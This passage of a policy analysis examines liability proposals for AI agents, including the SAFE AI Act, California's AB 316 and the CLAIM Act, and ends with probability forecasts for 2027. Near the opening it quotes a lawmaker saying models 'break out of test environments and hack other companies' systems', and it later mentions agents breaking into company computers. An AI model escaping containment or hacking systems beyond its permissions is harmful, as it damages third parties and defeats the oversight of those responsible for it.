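Lawmakers have paid less attention to agents that place mistaken orders than to agents that harm third parties. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups cited a summer "wave of multi-agent AI incidents" as a reason for binding safety standards. When Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer outlined their SAFE AI Act in November, Jacobs said companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

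Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was partly to blame. The victim also has to prove the rest of the case.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would go further by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months, and it has one Republican sponsor. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. A bipartisan group of senators wants civil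 and criminal liability for users as well as developers (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

Other bills address AI products more broadly. The AI LEAD Act (text on Congress.wiki) would create a federal product liability system for AI. The RISE Act would instead shield developers from some lawsuits if they published details of how their models work. Doctors and lawyers who used the models would remain liable to their clients. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* notes that the shield would not cover nonprofessional use, so it would not protect the developer of a shopping agent.

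The case for holding developers liable is that they can test and restrict a model before release, whereas a stranger whose computer it damages had no chance to refuse the risk. Developers can reply that they don't control which accounts and permissions a customer gives an agent. Two model state bills from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, assign liability differently. *Strict Liability Model Bill One Pager* (2026) would make frontier developers pay for catastrophic harm even if they had been careful, and would exempt the businesses and people using their models. *Product Liability Model Bill One Pager* (2026) would treat the developer as a manufacturer but let courts divide responsibility among developers, distributors and businesses that deploy the model. The second approach suits everyday accidents better, because a business that gives an agent unlimited access to its bank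 account has contributed to any loss that follows.

None of this would help the shopper with ten boxes of paper very much. She is the agent's user, so proposals about third parties do not cover her. The EU's revised product liability rules, which cover software placed on the market after December 9, 2026, let people claim compensation for injury and damage to property or data, but not for purely financial losses.

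### Ride-hailing, crypto lending or neither

Ride-hailing is the obvious comparison for shopping agents, because Uber and Perplexity both said they supplied software to people making their own arrangements. Legislators could create a new category for agents, as California did for Uber, and require them to identify themselves, keep records and obey spending limits. Most developers could comply without giving up the product.

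But the California commission already had authority over passenger transport, and no agency has similar authority over everything an agent might do for its user. Uber also threatened an industry that needed permits to operate, whereas people have never needed a permit to shop for a friend.

Crypto lending is a closer precedent for trading agents than for shopping agents. Without waiting for Congress, a state securities regulator could use existing law to stop a company from selling an unregistered trading agent, as New Jersey did with the crypto lender BlockFi's accounts. For shopping agents, applying old law mostly means that the customer pays for the agent's mistake, which leaves officials with nothing to enforce. The SEC also later retreated from crypto cases, which is a reason not to expect much from federal regulators soon.

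All seven earlier cases are poor guides to agents in two respects. First, customers in those cases usually bore most of the risk, although ride-hailing also endangered other road users. An agent that breaks into a company's computers may harm only people who never used it. Second, established rivals in those cases needed a regulator, legislature or court to stop the new product, whereas Amazon can try to block an agent without one and negotiate with the developer if that fails. The two companies could set the rules by private contract before any official classifies the product.

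### Dates and features

For AI agents, the four dates are:

1. **Launch:** January 2025, when OpenAI released Operator, an agent that could use websites for paying subscribers.
2. **First official action:** March 2026, when the federal judge ruled against Perplexity.
3. **First binding ruling:** August 2026, when the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision. AB 316 became law earlier but covers AI in general.
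4. **Settled regime in most of the market:** not yet reached.

The first two lags are about 14 and 19 months, shorter than the medians of 28 and 40 months for the seven cases. These two lags mainly reflect how quickly Amazon sued, so they are weak evidence that regulators will move fast.

| Feature | Shopping agents | Trading agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting statute | no | yes |
| Licensed rivals | no | yes |
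| Identifiable victims | no | no |
| Campaigning users | no | no |
| Public benefit | yes | no |
| Friendly higher government | no | no |
| Separable harm | yes | yes |

Neither trading agents nor shopping agents have users who campaign for them, which predicts a ban, but their harm is separable, which predicts a license. A license is plausible for trading agents because brokers and advisers already have to register. Over the next few years, regulators are more likely to tolerate shopping agents than to ban or license them, since no official has tried to ban them and no license for them exists.

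### Forecasts

These forecasts date from December 6, 2026, and run to the end of 2027. Their ranges are judgments about how much each estimate could change if we chose a different past case. They are wider than would be reasonable for companion chatbots or AI advice, where states have already passed many similar laws.

| Event | Probability | Range | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress makes developers liable for AI systems' unintended actions against third parties | 6% | 2–20% | Several proposals exist, but the strongest has one Republican sponsor |
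| A state enacts a law specifically about purchases or payments by AI agents | 40% | 15–70% | States legislate quickly on AI, but few consumers have yet reported losses |
| A court orders Perplexity to keep its agent off Amazon, even temporarily | 20% | 8–45% | Contract claims remain open, but Amazon's evidence of harm was weak |
| Amazon and Perplexity settle | 35% | 15–60% | Both want more automated shopping, but disagree about who controls it |
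| A judge cites AB 316 in rejecting a defense that an AI acted autonomously | 20% | 7–45% | The law is in force, but lawyers may avoid a defense they know is barred |
| The SEC or a state securities regulator acts against a genuine AI trading agent for operating unregistered | 20% | 7–45% | State regulators can use existing law, as they did with BlockFi |
| A federal agency issues a final rule on who pays for an AI agent's mistaken purchase | 3% | 1–12% | Rulemaking is slow, and no agency has proposed one |

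The estimate for Congress would be higher if bills moved faster. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. A serious attack by an agent on a hospital or a bank could change that within weeks, as the 2019 lung injuries did for vaping, but the seven cases don't show how likely such an attack is.
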